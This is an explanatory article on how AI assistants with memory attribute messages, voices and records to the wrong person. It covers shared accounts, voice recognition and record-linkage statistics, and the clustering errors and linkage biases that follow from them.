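# Misattributed identity in AI assistants that model individual users

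## How an assistant links what it sees to a person

An AI assistant with memory is a chatbot or voice assistant that keeps information about the people who use it and draws on that information in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Alexa+ all work this way in late 2026. The memory is useful only if the assistant correctly identifies whose words, purchases, voice and files it is handling. Misattributed identity occurs when the assistant files something under the wrong person, and then advises, shops or writes for that person based on someone else's tastes and plans.

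A *signal* is anything an assistant learns from, such as a message, a search, a photo or a spoken request. An *identifier* is whatever a system uses to stand for a person, such as an account, a phone number, a device or a voiceprint (a stored model of how a person's voice sounds). The *user model* is the assistant's representation of one person. It includes what the person stated and what software inferred, including the person's presumed goals.

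### From a signal to an action

Suppose a couple, Mara and Jonas, share a ChatGPT account that Mara opened in her own name. The smart speaker in their kitchen runs on Mara's Amazon account. Jonas sits down at the laptop, where ChatGPT is already open, and asks which shoes would suit someone with flat feet who is running a first marathon in April.

His question reaches the assistant under an identifier, Mara's account. Software picks out details that look worth keeping, perhaps that the user has flat feet and is training for an April marathon, and stores them in the user model attached to that account. Two weeks later, Mara asks for ideas for a spring holiday. The assistant searches the user model, finds the marathon, and passes it to the language model along with her question. The language model can be the same for every user, because the added text makes the answer personal. Mara gets an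 itinerary with rest days and flat running routes. If the assistant can also make bookings, it may book her a hotel near the starting line.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT saves about its users, using the chat histories of 80 people who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. When ChatGPT classified something as useful for later, it called an internal tool named "bio", which wrote a short entry to the account's memory. The histories of 65 of the 80 people contained such entries, 2,050 in total. In conversations that produced at least one entry, roughly one message in eleven triggered one.

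Users asked ChatGPT to save very few of these entries. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request in only 4%. The search would have missed requests worded differently, but there would have to be a great many of those to change the conclusion. Of the entries ChatGPT kept, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear, wish or intention. These figures are rough because another language model classified the entries, and its personal-data labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

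The same study found that 84% of the entries rested directly on what the user had written, which the researchers take as a sign of faithful memory. Such entries are faithful to the conversation, but they may still describe the wrong person. The entry about Jonas's marathon would easily pass this test because somebody typed those words into Mara's account, and comparing the entry with the chat it came from will not usually show whether that person was Mara.

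The next step, retrieval, doesn't necessarily catch the mistake either. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for stored context when that context is likely to improve a response. It may also use remembered details in web searches, for example using a diet or home town to narrow a search for restaurants. But a fact can be relevant and still be about the wrong person. An April marathon is relevant to an April holiday, even though the marathon isn't Mara's.

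The information an assistant retrieves can then affect its actions as well as its writing. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude's chat and Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks such as preparing documents, now share one memory. In the company's example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and the memory already includes who the manager is and how she likes updates written. Alexa+ can also place orders, using the account's default payment and shipping settings, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. A mistake about who was speaking can therefore result in an order being charged and delivered.

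### False links and missed links

Jonas's marathon in Mara's user model is an example of a *false link*, which joins a signal or record to a person it does not belong to. A *missed link* is a failure to join signals or records that belong to the same person. False links cause *contamination*, where a profile holds another person's information. Missed links lead to *fragmentation*, where one person's information is split across several profiles.

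The same mistake often produces both problems. If Jonas also has his own account, the marathon is missing from it, and that assistant may suggest a ski trip for the last week of March. How serious fragmentation is depends on the missing fact. Usually the assistant just gives a blander answer, which is why fragmentation tends to look like the milder problem. But if Mara has mentioned her nut allergy only to the kitchen speaker, a separate chat assistant may suggest pesto.

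Assistants sometimes separate information about the same user by design. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each project in Claude, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory, separate from other projects and ordinary chats. A user who mentions an allergy in one project therefore can't count on Claude knowing about it elsewhere. Hardly anyone would call this an error, but it can have the same result as one, such as a recipe that contains the allergen.

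Computer scientists call the task of deciding which records refer to the same person *entity resolution*, and statisticians call it *record linkage*. When the evidence is imperfect, a stricter rule for joining records usually makes fewer false links but misses more true ones.

### What each assistant keeps, and whom it takes to be the user

ChatGPT and Claude identify the user by account. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of its memory keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when that seems relevant, so if Jonas asks about his shoes from Mara's account, it could call him Mara.

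Claude saves memory as a set of topics during the conversation. Anthropic says these topics include the user's role and projects, communication preferences, and "the people and places in your work and life". By default, Claude leaves out sensitive matters such as health and religion, but users can choose to include them. A user model normally contains a lot of information about other people, such as the user's managers, friends and children. It should, as long as the assistant keeps track of which facts are about them rather than the user.

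Gemini also starts from an account, but a personal Google account has far more attached to it. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes connections to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, as well as to past chats. Spoken conversations in Gemini Live have also been able to use memories of past chats since June 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). A photo library is an awkward source for a user model because most of the people in it are not the user, so Google requires users to turn on face grouping and select their own face before Gemini can personalise answers from their photos. This precaution is sensible, but text has no equally simple equivalent, because people don't go through a shared chat history marking which sentences are theirs. According to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026), the Memory summary that Google began rolling out in November sorts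 what Gemini has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.

Alexa+ has the most complicated definition of a user, which makes sense for a product kept in a shared space like a kitchen. Amazon associates requests with an Amazon account and personalises answers using order history, music and earlier conversations. For example, someone who tells Alexa they like Thai food may later hear about Thai restaurants. Within the account, each member of a household can have a profile. Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* lists voice, face and a phone near the device as three ways to recognise which member is present.

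Amazon advertises that, with voice ID switched on, Alexa+ picks songs by the preferences of the person speaking "rather than music your household has been playing collectively". Without voice ID, the musical taste Alexa+ has learned may be that of a whole household. *How to turn on personal results on your Google Home* (Persaud, 2026) describes a similar approach to the same problem on Google's speakers, which offer separate personal results for each family member. The problem is relevant to many people, since Amazon (2026) puts the number of customers using the new Alexa experiences in the hundreds of millions.

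### Why logging in does not settle who is speaking

A password does not fully solve this problem. It is used for *authentication*, the check that someone may use an account. That check happens once, at login, and does not show who is at the keyboard an hour later. Mara logged in on the laptop, perhaps in the spring, and Jonas asked about shoes in the autumn. The problem is worse on a speaker, because one person signs in when setting up the device and then everyone within earshot talks to it.

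Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* describes one family's experience. The writer's 10-year-old asked Alexa+ to show recent orders, and the device displayed and read out the presents the writer had bought for him. Alexa+ had the right account and the right orders, but the person asking was not the parent. The writer's advice afterwards included setting up voice profiles. Alexa+ can just as easily record information under the wrong person. If the boy asks about dinosaurs all week and Alexa+ does not recognise his voice, his questions go into the history of his parent's account.

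Some features are open to the whole household by design. Alexa+ can save notes that people dictate, and Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* warns that the notes are available to anyone using a supported device logged into the account. If Mara asks the kitchen speaker to remember her plans for Jonas's birthday, Jonas could retrieve them.

Amazon's advice to families can also put more people behind a single login. Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts on a device, so Amazon suggests, as one option, registering all of a family's devices under one account and creating a profile for each person. This is reasonable, but Alexa must then tell people apart by voice instead of by login. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, voice recognition determines whose calendar a person hears and adds to, and households can use it to limit who may place orders. Amazon says that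 Alexa may fail to recognise a child's voice, and that when this happens on a device not set to children's mode, the parental controls do not apply.

### Five ways a link fails

Mara and Jonas's household can produce all the main failures. In the marathon question, several people are behind one identifier. The account is meant to identify Mara, but two people use it, and the assistant can only tell them apart by the content of their messages. Some information from a shared account isn't about any one person. In an interview for Eadicicco's *Amazon’s big plan to beat ChatGPT*, Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, described asking Alexa for the top five places his family had wanted to eat the last time they were choosing a restaurant. That shortlist reflects the family's preferences, so an assistant would be wrong to record it as any one person's taste.

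An identifier can also pass from one person to another. If Mara gives up her phone number and the phone company assigns it to a stranger months later, a service that identifies customers by number may show the stranger Mara's history or add the stranger's orders to it. This error is hard to notice because the link was correct for years, and it can become false without anyone entering wrong information.

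A system can also wrongly merge separate profiles. Suppose a shop has separate customer records for M. Weber and J. Weber, who share an address and a payment card, and a program that removes duplicates combines them. An assistant that reads the combined record then treats the two people as one.

This result can also arise in a way specific to assistants, because people can now transfer memory from one to another. Claude accepts memories from other assistants, and Google launched an import tool for Gemini in March 2026. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines the demonstration for Google's tool, in which a user pastes in a summary of what another assistant had stored. It objects that such a log records "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". When a couple shares an account, it can also be unclear which of them "you" refers to. If Jonas opens his own Gemini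 account and imports the shared account's memory, Mara's nut allergy is imported too, and the pasted summary gives the new assistant little information for separating her facts from his.

Voice recognition can fail even when users have set it up properly. Suppose Jonas and Mara, a couple, each have a profile and a voice ID on their kitchen speaker. When Jonas has a cold, the speaker mistakes him for Mara and adds his dentist's appointment to her calendar. This is a false link for Mara and a missed link for Jonas. If the speaker had matched his voice to nobody, there would be only the missed link.

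The last failure occurs when a signal comes from the right person but is about someone else. Mara, using her own account and voice, asks for vegan recipes because her sister is coming to dinner. The assistant identifies Mara correctly, but makes an error if it extracts "is vegan" and stores it as a fact about her. Stronger passwords and better voice recognition would not prevent this, since the assistant already knows who is talking. It also needs to work out whom the request is about and record the answer, for instance as an *owner label*, a note stored with a memory entry identifying the person the entry belongs to. Sometimes the user supplies the label unasked, as in "What is my son's shoe size?", one of the sample requests on Amazon's help page. If a parent just orders trainers in size 7, the assistant has to guess whose size it is.

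## How records are matched to people and where matching fails

An assistant uses the account to select which user model to open. But some of the information in that model may come from records that other software has already sorted by person, such as a shop's customer files. That software rarely has one number that identifies a customer everywhere, so it must match records using names, addresses, birth dates and phone numbers, which people share, change and misspell.

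### Comparing two records

Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe the usual steps. The software first puts all records into the same format. It then sorts them into blocks, for example by birth year, and compares only records within the same block. It scores each pair, groups the records that match, and builds one representative record from each group. Blocking avoids most of the comparisons, since a million records make about 500 billion pairs, but two records that land in different blocks usually can't be matched later. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, give the example of Marie Curie, who appears in one record under that name and in another as Salomea Skłodowska. If the records share nothing else, no later step will match them.

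The first computer program for matching records dates from 1959. Newcombe and colleagues used it to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. They sorted the records into blocks using Soundex, a code that groups names by sound, so the spellings Ayad and Ayot fell in the same block. Binette and Steorts report that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

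Ten years later, the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter gave the method a general theory. For each field, the theory uses the probability *m* that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees when they belong to different people. The likelihood ratio, *m*/*u*, measures how strongly agreement counts as evidence of a match. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) illustrates this with birth years, which almost always agree between two records of one person and rarely between records of two people. If 95% of true pairs agree on birth year and 1.9% of other pairs do, agreement is 50 times as likely for a true pair. Disagreement counts against a match because it is about 20 times as likely for records of different people. Rare values can count for more than common ones, so a shared first name is better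 evidence if the name is Xander than if it is John.

The simplest version of the method multiplies the ratios of all the fields. If agreement on surname is 100 times more likely for a true pair, and agreement on birth year is 50 times more likely, then agreement on both is 5,000 times more likely. This is correct only if the fields agree or disagree independently, which they don't within a household. M. Weber and J. Weber share a surname, an address and a payment card largely because they are a couple, but the simple version counts these as three separate pieces of evidence. Binette and Steorts cite a comparison in which models that accounted for such overlaps improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when the fields were good at it. Fields such as surname and address are especially poor at telling members of one household apart.

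Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, trace the two kinds of error to two weaknesses in the fields being compared. Records of the same person often disagree on a field with typing errors or gaps, which leads to missed links. Records of different people often agree on a field with few possible values, such as sex or region, which leads to false links.

### Why strong agreement can still be a wrong match

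A likelihood ratio of 5,000 sounds conclusive. Whether it is depends on how many of the pairs were true matches to begin with.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customer records, two for each of 5,000 people. These records make about 50 million pairs, of which 5,000, or one in 10,000, are true matches. If 90% of the true matches agree on surname and birth year, that is 4,500 pairs. If the other pairs are 5,000 times less likely to agree, at 0.018%, about 9,000 of them still agree by coincidence, because there are nearly 50 million. Only a third of the 13,500 pairs that agree are true matches.

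The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If *R* is the likelihood ratio and *p* is the share of candidate pairs that truly match, the probability that a pair matches is

*Rp* / (*Rp* + 1 − *p*).

To be 95% sure of a match, the shop would need agreement that is about 190,000 times more likely for true pairs than for false ones. That means comparing more fields. Matching also gets harder as the shop grows. With 100,000 records, again two per person, only one pair in 100,000 is a true match, and a pair that agrees on surname and birth year has about a one in 21 chance of being one. A rule that worked well in a small trial can therefore produce mostly false links in a large database.

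Blocking improves the starting odds that a pair matches, because it removes many pairs that obviously don't, but it adds no evidence about the pairs that remain. If the software compares only customers with the same surname, every remaining pair agrees on surname, so the surname can't count again in the score.

### Where to draw the line

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. They proved that, for given limits on wrong links and wrong rejections, ranking pairs by likelihood ratio leaves the fewest pairs to review. In practice, people have often set the thresholds by judgement. For the 1990 US census, staff set them by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs, according to a 1995 paper that Binette and Steorts quote.

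No threshold perfectly separates pairs of records that belong to the same person from pairs that don't, because the two groups' scores overlap. The old and new records of a woman who changed her surname and moved may score low, while the records of a father and son with the same name and address score high. Raising the threshold removes some false links, like the one between the father and son, but also some true ones, like the woman's. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

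In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) report that a stricter setting of one linkage program cut the estimated share of false links in an Italian household survey from 39% to 18%, but left fewer linked records to analyse. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), which follows African American children through old US censuses, linked 52% of sons to their adult records with one set of links but only 17% with a more conservative one.

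The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Tepping worked this out in 1968 by comparing the expected harm of each decision. For a pair with a one-in-three chance of matching, linking is the better choice only if a missed link would do more than twice as much harm as a false one. That may be true of Mara's nut allergy but is hardly true of her taste in music, so an assistant that uses one threshold for everything will make the wrong decision about one of them.

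The trade-off holds only while the evidence stays the same. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-serve pipeline, which staff can run on their own data without designing a new matching program each time. The pipeline applies vetoes, such as a rule that two restaurants with different phone numbers are different restaurants whatever their score. It also requires more confidence before matching records with few completed fields. Together, these measures raised purity, the share of records belonging to the main entity in their group, from 77.7% to 89.7% on a collection of 194,000 music records. To find more true matches, the pipeline searches for candidate pairs in several ways, because a lower threshold cannot recover a pair that the software never compared.

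### How one bad link merges strangers

After scoring the pairs, the software sorts the records into people. The standard rule is that if record A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same person. Matches are uncertain, and under this rule one wrong match can join two whole groups of records.

Pavani and colleagues give the example of a restaurant called Sakura Sushi, with one branch in Portland and another in Seattle. Each branch has a record with its own phone number and address. A third record contains only the restaurant's name. Because nothing in it conflicts with either branch's record, it matches Portland with a score of 0.91 and Seattle with 0.88. The chaining rule then merges the two branches, although the software never compared them directly and would have found different phone numbers if it had. An online order that lists only "Weber" and a street address could join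 Mara's records to Jonas's in the same way.

One study compared three ways of grouping records on six public collections. Centre-based clustering lets each record join only its best match, so a bad link cannot spread. Chaining follows every link. The study's own method, verified merge, starts with centre-based groups and then checks any two linked groups. It picks up to three typical records from each group and compares each one with those from the other group. If any comparison fails, the groups stay separate.

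The table gives their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of joined pairs that match, with recall, the share of matching pairs that the software joined. A perfect score is 1.

| Collection and number of records | Centre-based | Chaining | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (864) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora, academic references (1,879) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements (3,054) | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
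| DBLP-Scholar, academic references (66,879) | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz, music (193,750) | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV, structured records (5,000,000) | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Centre-based clustering joins too few records. On Cora, nearly all the pairs it joined were right, but it split true groups into pieces, many of which chaining put back together. On the two largest collections, chaining merged so many unrelated records that its scores fell to almost nothing. Verified merge avoided most of this damage, but on MusicBrainz it scored about half as well as centre-based clustering, and on NCV half of the pairs it joined were still wrong.

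Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when the precision of the underlying matches is above 0.9, but in their own test on the settlements, chaining made the result worse even though centre-based precision was 0.994. They ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Chaining can work well on large collections. Lauren and colleagues tested it on 6.9 million South African HIV laboratory records. At its best threshold, it reached a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 92.7%. They then tried methods that look at the whole pattern of links. If two dense groups of records are joined by a single link, that link is probably a mistake, whereas a link of middling strength inside a dense group is probably right. The best of these methods, Leiden, reduced both kinds of error, raising precision to 95.9% and recall to 95.1%. On a synthetic collection of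 50,000 historical records, a version of Leiden raised recall from 81.5% to 91.2% and precision by about one percentage point.

These gains depended partly on deleting weak links before grouping and then rejoining groups that had a very strong link between them. Without those steps, one version of Leiden reached only 89.3% precision on the HIV records, well below chaining. A cluster of many weak links, such as those between people with a common first name, can look like one person.

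The same kind of merger can happen inside an assistant's memory. *ICM-Bench* (2026) documents a case in which an AI agent that builds a long-term memory from video linked different speakers' voices. In its notes, the agent then used one identifier for both people at a desk and named that identifier Sarah.

Checking every link by hand is rarely possible. In one test in *TransClean* (2025), a matching program accepted 213,000 pairs of company records. The paper's method looks for false links by examining the matches that a chain implies but the program has never scored. If A is linked to B and B to C, but A and C clearly differ, at least one of those two links must be false.

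### Scoring a merged profile

If a shop's software merges six of Mara's records and four of Jonas's into one customer profile, the error will look more or less serious depending on what the accuracy score counts.

Pairwise scores count pairs of records. The ten records in the merged profile make 45 pairs. Fifteen of these join two of Mara's records and six join two of Jonas's, so 21 are correct. Pairwise precision is therefore 21/45, or 0.47. Pairwise recall is 1 because the profile contains every true pair.

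*A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) describes the version of B-cubed that scores each record. A record's precision is the share of its group that belongs to the same person, and its recall is the share of that person's records that are in the group. Each of Mara's six records has a precision of 6/10, and each of Jonas's four has 4/10. Average precision is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52, and recall is again 1. The version in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) gives equal weight to each person rather than each record, so precision is 0.50.

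For the ten records alone, the scores are close, but they diverge when groups differ in size, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. If the shop also has a café owner whose 100 records the software has grouped correctly, those records add 4,950 correct pairs. Pairwise precision then rises from 0.47 to 0.995, although Mara and Jonas's profile is as muddled as before. B-cubed precision also rises, but only to 0.96. To keep large groups from dominating the score, Lauren and colleagues compare each record with just one reference record from its group. None of these scores directly gives the number of people who have someone else's records in their profile, which in this example is two out of three.

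### Estimating errors without an answer key

All these scores require someone to know which records truly belong together, and usually nobody does. Ritchie and Smith (2018) point out in *Confidentiality and linked data* that if anyone knew which links were wrong, one would expect the software to correct them. Even a national census can face this problem. Germany plans to base its 2031 census on official registers, and *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) reports finding no published studies of missing identifiers or register coverage errors in German administrative data.

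Companies often report the match rate instead, the share of records for which the software found some match. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) shows that this rate can reveal little about whether the matches are correct. In 2019 and 2020, a polling company had two vendors, LiveRamp and Kochava, match US voter records to mobile advertising identifiers. LiveRamp found devices for 65% of the voters submitted. The pollsters could then survey people on some of these devices and compare their stated age and gender with the voter record.

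Age bracket and gender both agreed in only 21.8% of the LiveRamp links that could be checked, and in 23.6% of the pairs that Kochava labelled as the same individual. Some of this agreement is coincidence. If wrong links agree 10% of the time and correct ones always do, the share of correct Kochava links is (0.236 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 15%. The same calculation gives about 13% for LiveRamp.

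These are rough estimates from old products, and the LiveRamp check covered just 119 links. The Kochava figure counts pairs, so a device linked to several voters adds wrong pairs even if one of the voters is right. Assuming that wrong links never agree by chance would raise the Kochava figure only to about 24%.

Another approach is to check a sample by hand. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) gives ways to estimate precision and recall from sampled records or groups, but the sample has to represent the full database. *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (2015) warns that good results on a small test set may not carry over to millions of records, as the base-rate example suggests.

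Robach and colleagues estimate the *false discovery rate*, the share of links that are false, by adding invented people to the data. Suppose a shop links its loyalty-card list to a file of 10,000 customers and gets 2,000 links. It then adds 1,000 invented customers who statistically resemble the real ones to the file and links the two again. If 30 of the invented customers get a link, all 30 links must be false. The real file is ten times larger, so it probably contains about 300 false links, and the false discovery rate is about 300/2,000, or 15%.

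The new method, which adds invented people to the data, was tested on records whose true matches were known. On the full Italian survey, 70% of the links made by a program called FastLink were false. The method estimated about 64%, while FastLink's own match probabilities implied about 13%. Across all the tests, the method's estimates were off by about 15% of the true rate on average, but they can be much further off. For another program in northern Italy, the method estimated about 17% when the true rate was 7%.

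This method may work less well for households. It creates the invented people independently, so they resemble the population as a whole, but Jonas resembles Mara far more closely than a random customer does. If most false links join people who live together, the estimate will probably be too low.

### Whose records go wrong

Matching errors tend to be more common in some groups than in others. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* used data from children's intensive care to test the method that links English hospital records. The method made false matches at a rate of 0.2% and missed 4.1% of true ones. Patients from ethnic minorities and patients with missing data had more errors. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* counted 636 false matches and 297 missed ones against nearly 72,000 correct ones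 in another English dataset, which links babies to their mothers. Both kinds of error were more common among babies from non-White backgrounds and among twins and other multiple births. Multiple births made up 2.7% of the correct matches but about 20% of the false ones.

Of fourteen studies on ethnicity in the review *Data Linkage*, seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, Australian-born mothers had lower linkage rates because they more often used private hospitals, which did not record mothers' full names. This suggests that much of the inequality comes from how institutions collect data.

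Names and addresses account for many of the other matching failures. According to *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025), records are harder to match for women who take a spouse's surname, people who move, and Hispanic people, whose names fit poorly with comparison methods designed for English names. *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records* cites earlier research that found more misspelt names and wrong birth dates in the records of ethnic minorities. Under a strict matching rule, such errors cause missed links. When Georgia required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, a typing error could put a registration on hold, and a 2018 analysis showed that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

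Common names cause a different problem. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* found that sons in the US census data were more likely to be linked if they were lighter-skinned or literate. Most of the sons who couldn't be linked had several plausible matches. The study suggests that literate and richer families may have chosen less common names, which are easier to link.

Software can add to these differences at more than one step. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) shows that blocking may lose more true pairs from a minority group before any records are compared. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024) reports that scores can be distributed differently in each group, so changing the threshold to improve overall results may widen the gap between groups.

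One remedy is to account for some people's names being misspelt more often than others'. In a simulation, *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* reduced bias by adjusting the match weights to the error rates of different groups of people. Adjusting them to the error rates of different organisations also reduced bias, and a company could do that without recording anyone's ethnicity.

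## Several people behind one account or device

When Mara and Jonas share an account, the assistant receives their data already combined, so they appear to be one user with Jonas's flat feet and Mara's nut allergy.

When several people share an account, a stricter matching threshold can't help tell them apart, because the account matches every time. The software has to find differences in how each person uses the account, such as what they ask about and when.

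### How common sharing is

The largest study of how many people share a device comes from web search. In *From Devices to People*, White, Hassan and colleagues (2014) studied search logs from about 1.75 million US computers. The owners had agreed to install logging software, and each person had to indicate when they were searching. More than one person searched on 56.5% of the computers. The average was 2.39 people per computer, close to the average US household size of 2.55. The logs date from 2011 to 2013, when fewer people had smartphones, so the share of devices with several users is probably lower today.

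People also share their phones, often without noticing. For *She'll just grab any device that's closer* (2016), Matthews, Liao and colleagues asked 25 Americans to record in a diary, for three weeks, every time they saw people share a device. The participants reported 591 occasions, and phones accounted for 42% of entries in the average diary, about the same share as computers. Several participants had thought of their phones as personal and were surprised to find that they shared them. The researchers had picked people whose households already shared a device at least once a month, so the diaries can't show how common sharing is in general, but they do suggest that surveys relying on memory will undercount it.

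Estimates of account sharing depend on the question asked. *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!* (Song, You and Lee, 2021) cites a survey of 5,721 people in the UK and US in which 65% shared a Netflix account. WARC's *ARF study reveals the prevalence of US device and account sharing* reports that just over a third of US Netflix account holders give relatives their password.

Figures on how many people share chatbot accounts are hard to find. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026, which shows only how many people could be sharing. The nearest evidence is a survey from early 2023, reported in *Understanding How People Share Passwords* (Moh, Yang and colleagues, 2024). All 300 respondents shared at least one account; 91% shared a streaming account and 42% a shopping account, but only 1% shared email. A chatbot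 subscription costs money each month, like streaming, but its contents are closer to email, so it is hard to guess which pattern people follow.

About half of the shared accounts that Moh and colleagues examined began as one person's account. In most of those cases, nobody changed the password when the sharing began. An account like Mara's may therefore already hold a detailed profile of one person when a second person starts using it. The survey counted an account as shared only if people exchanged a username and password, so it would have missed Jonas, who sat down at an open laptop.

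### Why people share

Matthews and colleagues also interviewed 24 of the diary keepers, who told 228 stories about sharing devices and accounts. The researchers sorted the stories into six types. The last column below applies each type to an assistant.

| Type of sharing | Share of stories | What the assistant would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing: someone briefly uses another person's device | 47% | A few of the borrower's questions under the owner's name |
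| Mutual use: several people regularly use one device or account | 21% | A long mixture of everyone's questions |
| Setup: someone sets up a device or account for another person | 11% | Settings and details that the helper chose |
| Accidental: someone gets into an account the owner meant to keep private | 9% | Questions the owner doesn't know about |
| Helping: someone does a task for the owner | 7% | The owner's request in the helper's words |
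| Broadcasting: people look at one screen together | 4% | A request that may reflect several people's interests |

Attribution is harder when one person types for another. If Mara is driving and Jonas types her question into her phone, the question belongs in her user model. Software that recognised Jonas's writing style and moved the question to his profile would correctly identify who typed it but attribute the question to the wrong person.

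Most sharing happened because it was convenient and people trusted each other. They picked up whichever phone was closer and rarely supervised a partner who borrowed theirs. Some sharing continued long after people had stopped thinking about it. One father gave his son an old iPad still signed in to the father's work Google account, and the videos the boy watched showed up on all of his father's devices.

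People also share accounts to save money. In interviews with 31 people who shared streaming accounts in South Korea, Song and colleagues found groups that had formed only to split the cost, whatever the relationship between the members. If people split a chatbot subscription in the same way, the chatbot's memory could mix information about near strangers.

### Splitting an account by taste

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, ran into the problem of shared accounts well before chat assistants did. In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) tried to work out from film ratings alone whether two people were using an account and, if so, who had rated each film.

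In their model, a short list of numbers describes each film. Software learns these numbers, the film's features, from the ratings of all users. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the person's rating of a film is

*r* = *u* · *v* + *z* + noise,

where *v* is the film's features, *u* is the person's weights and *z* is how generous the person is overall. The product *u* · *v* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

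Suppose the only feature is how romantic a film is. Mara gives more romantic films more stars, and Jonas gives them fewer. On a graph, her ratings lie close to a rising line and his close to a falling one. A single line fitted to all the points would be nearly flat and describe neither person's ratings. With more features, the lines become planes in a higher-dimensional space, but the task is still to find the two planes and decide which one each rating belongs to.

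The software has neither the planes nor a record of who gave which rating. Zhang and colleagues tested one method, a form of expectation maximisation, that starts by sorting the films into two piles at random. It fits a profile to each pile and moves every film to the pile whose profile better predicts its rating, then repeats these two steps to reduce the prediction error.

To check the results, the researchers needed shared accounts for which they knew who had rated what, so they merged the ratings of people who had separate accounts. They did this for 272 real two-person households in a public dataset called CAMRa2011 and for 300 random pairs of Netflix users. They also ran the method on individuals whose ratings they had split at random, to see how well it could score by chance.

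The method did better than chance could plausibly explain for 88% of the Netflix pairs, but only 41% of the real households. People who live together probably have more similar tastes than strangers do. Each Netflix user had also rated at least 500 films, which gave the method plenty of data.

The method fails when two people's tastes are alike. Zhang and colleagues point out that telling such people apart makes little difference to the predicted ratings. The failure is therefore less of a concern for a film service than for an assistant, because Mara and Jonas may love the same restaurants while only one of them is allergic to nuts.

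Even in difficult households, the method could assign with high confidence the few films that fitted one profile well and the other badly. A system that labelled only these clear cases would make fewer mistakes but would leave most of the history unlabelled.

### Estimating how many people there are

All of this assumes that the software knows there are two people. To find out, Zhang and colleagues fitted one profile to an account and then two, and compared the errors. Two profiles nearly always fit better, even for one person, because they have more numbers to adjust. The software therefore treats the account as shared only if the improvement is large enough:

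MSE₁ − MSE₂ > *τ* (log *m*) / *m*.

MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the mean squared errors with one and two profiles, *m* is the number of films rated, and *τ* sets how strict the test is.

In the CAMRa2011 data, a randomly chosen merged household showed more sign of sharing than a randomly chosen individual about 77% of the time. The figure for Netflix was 98%, but that test was too easy because it was built from accounts that the researchers' own methods had already classified as having one user.

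One setting of the test caught roughly 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. The test data contained two single-user accounts for every shared one, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the single-user accounts. If only one account in ten were shared, about three quarters of the flagged accounts would have only one user. Splitting those single-user accounts would cause fragmentation where there had been no error.

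Zhang and colleagues then applied two versions of the test to 54,390 real Netflix accounts. One version classified 32% of them as shared and the other 7%, and the true figure is unknown.

### Recommending to a mixed account

Even after separating two people's histories, a service must identify which person is present when it makes a recommendation, as Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues note in *Personalized Video Recommendations for Shared Accounts*. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by filling half of a six-film list for each member of the household. These lists contained 14% more of the members' favourites than lists from a single joint profile. A chat assistant can split its answers less easily, since half an itinerary for each person isn't much use to either.

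The separate profiles were also about 14% worse at predicting ratings. Combining the joint and individual profiles worked better than using either alone. White and Hassan Awadallah (2015), in *Personalizing Search on Shared Devices*, found a similar result with web searches. They knew exactly who had made each search, but always using that person's own history did not give the best predictions of what people would look at next. The predictions improved when a program chose, for each search, between the person's history and the whole computer's. This is probably because a personal history is cleaner but shorter, and people who live together share some interests.

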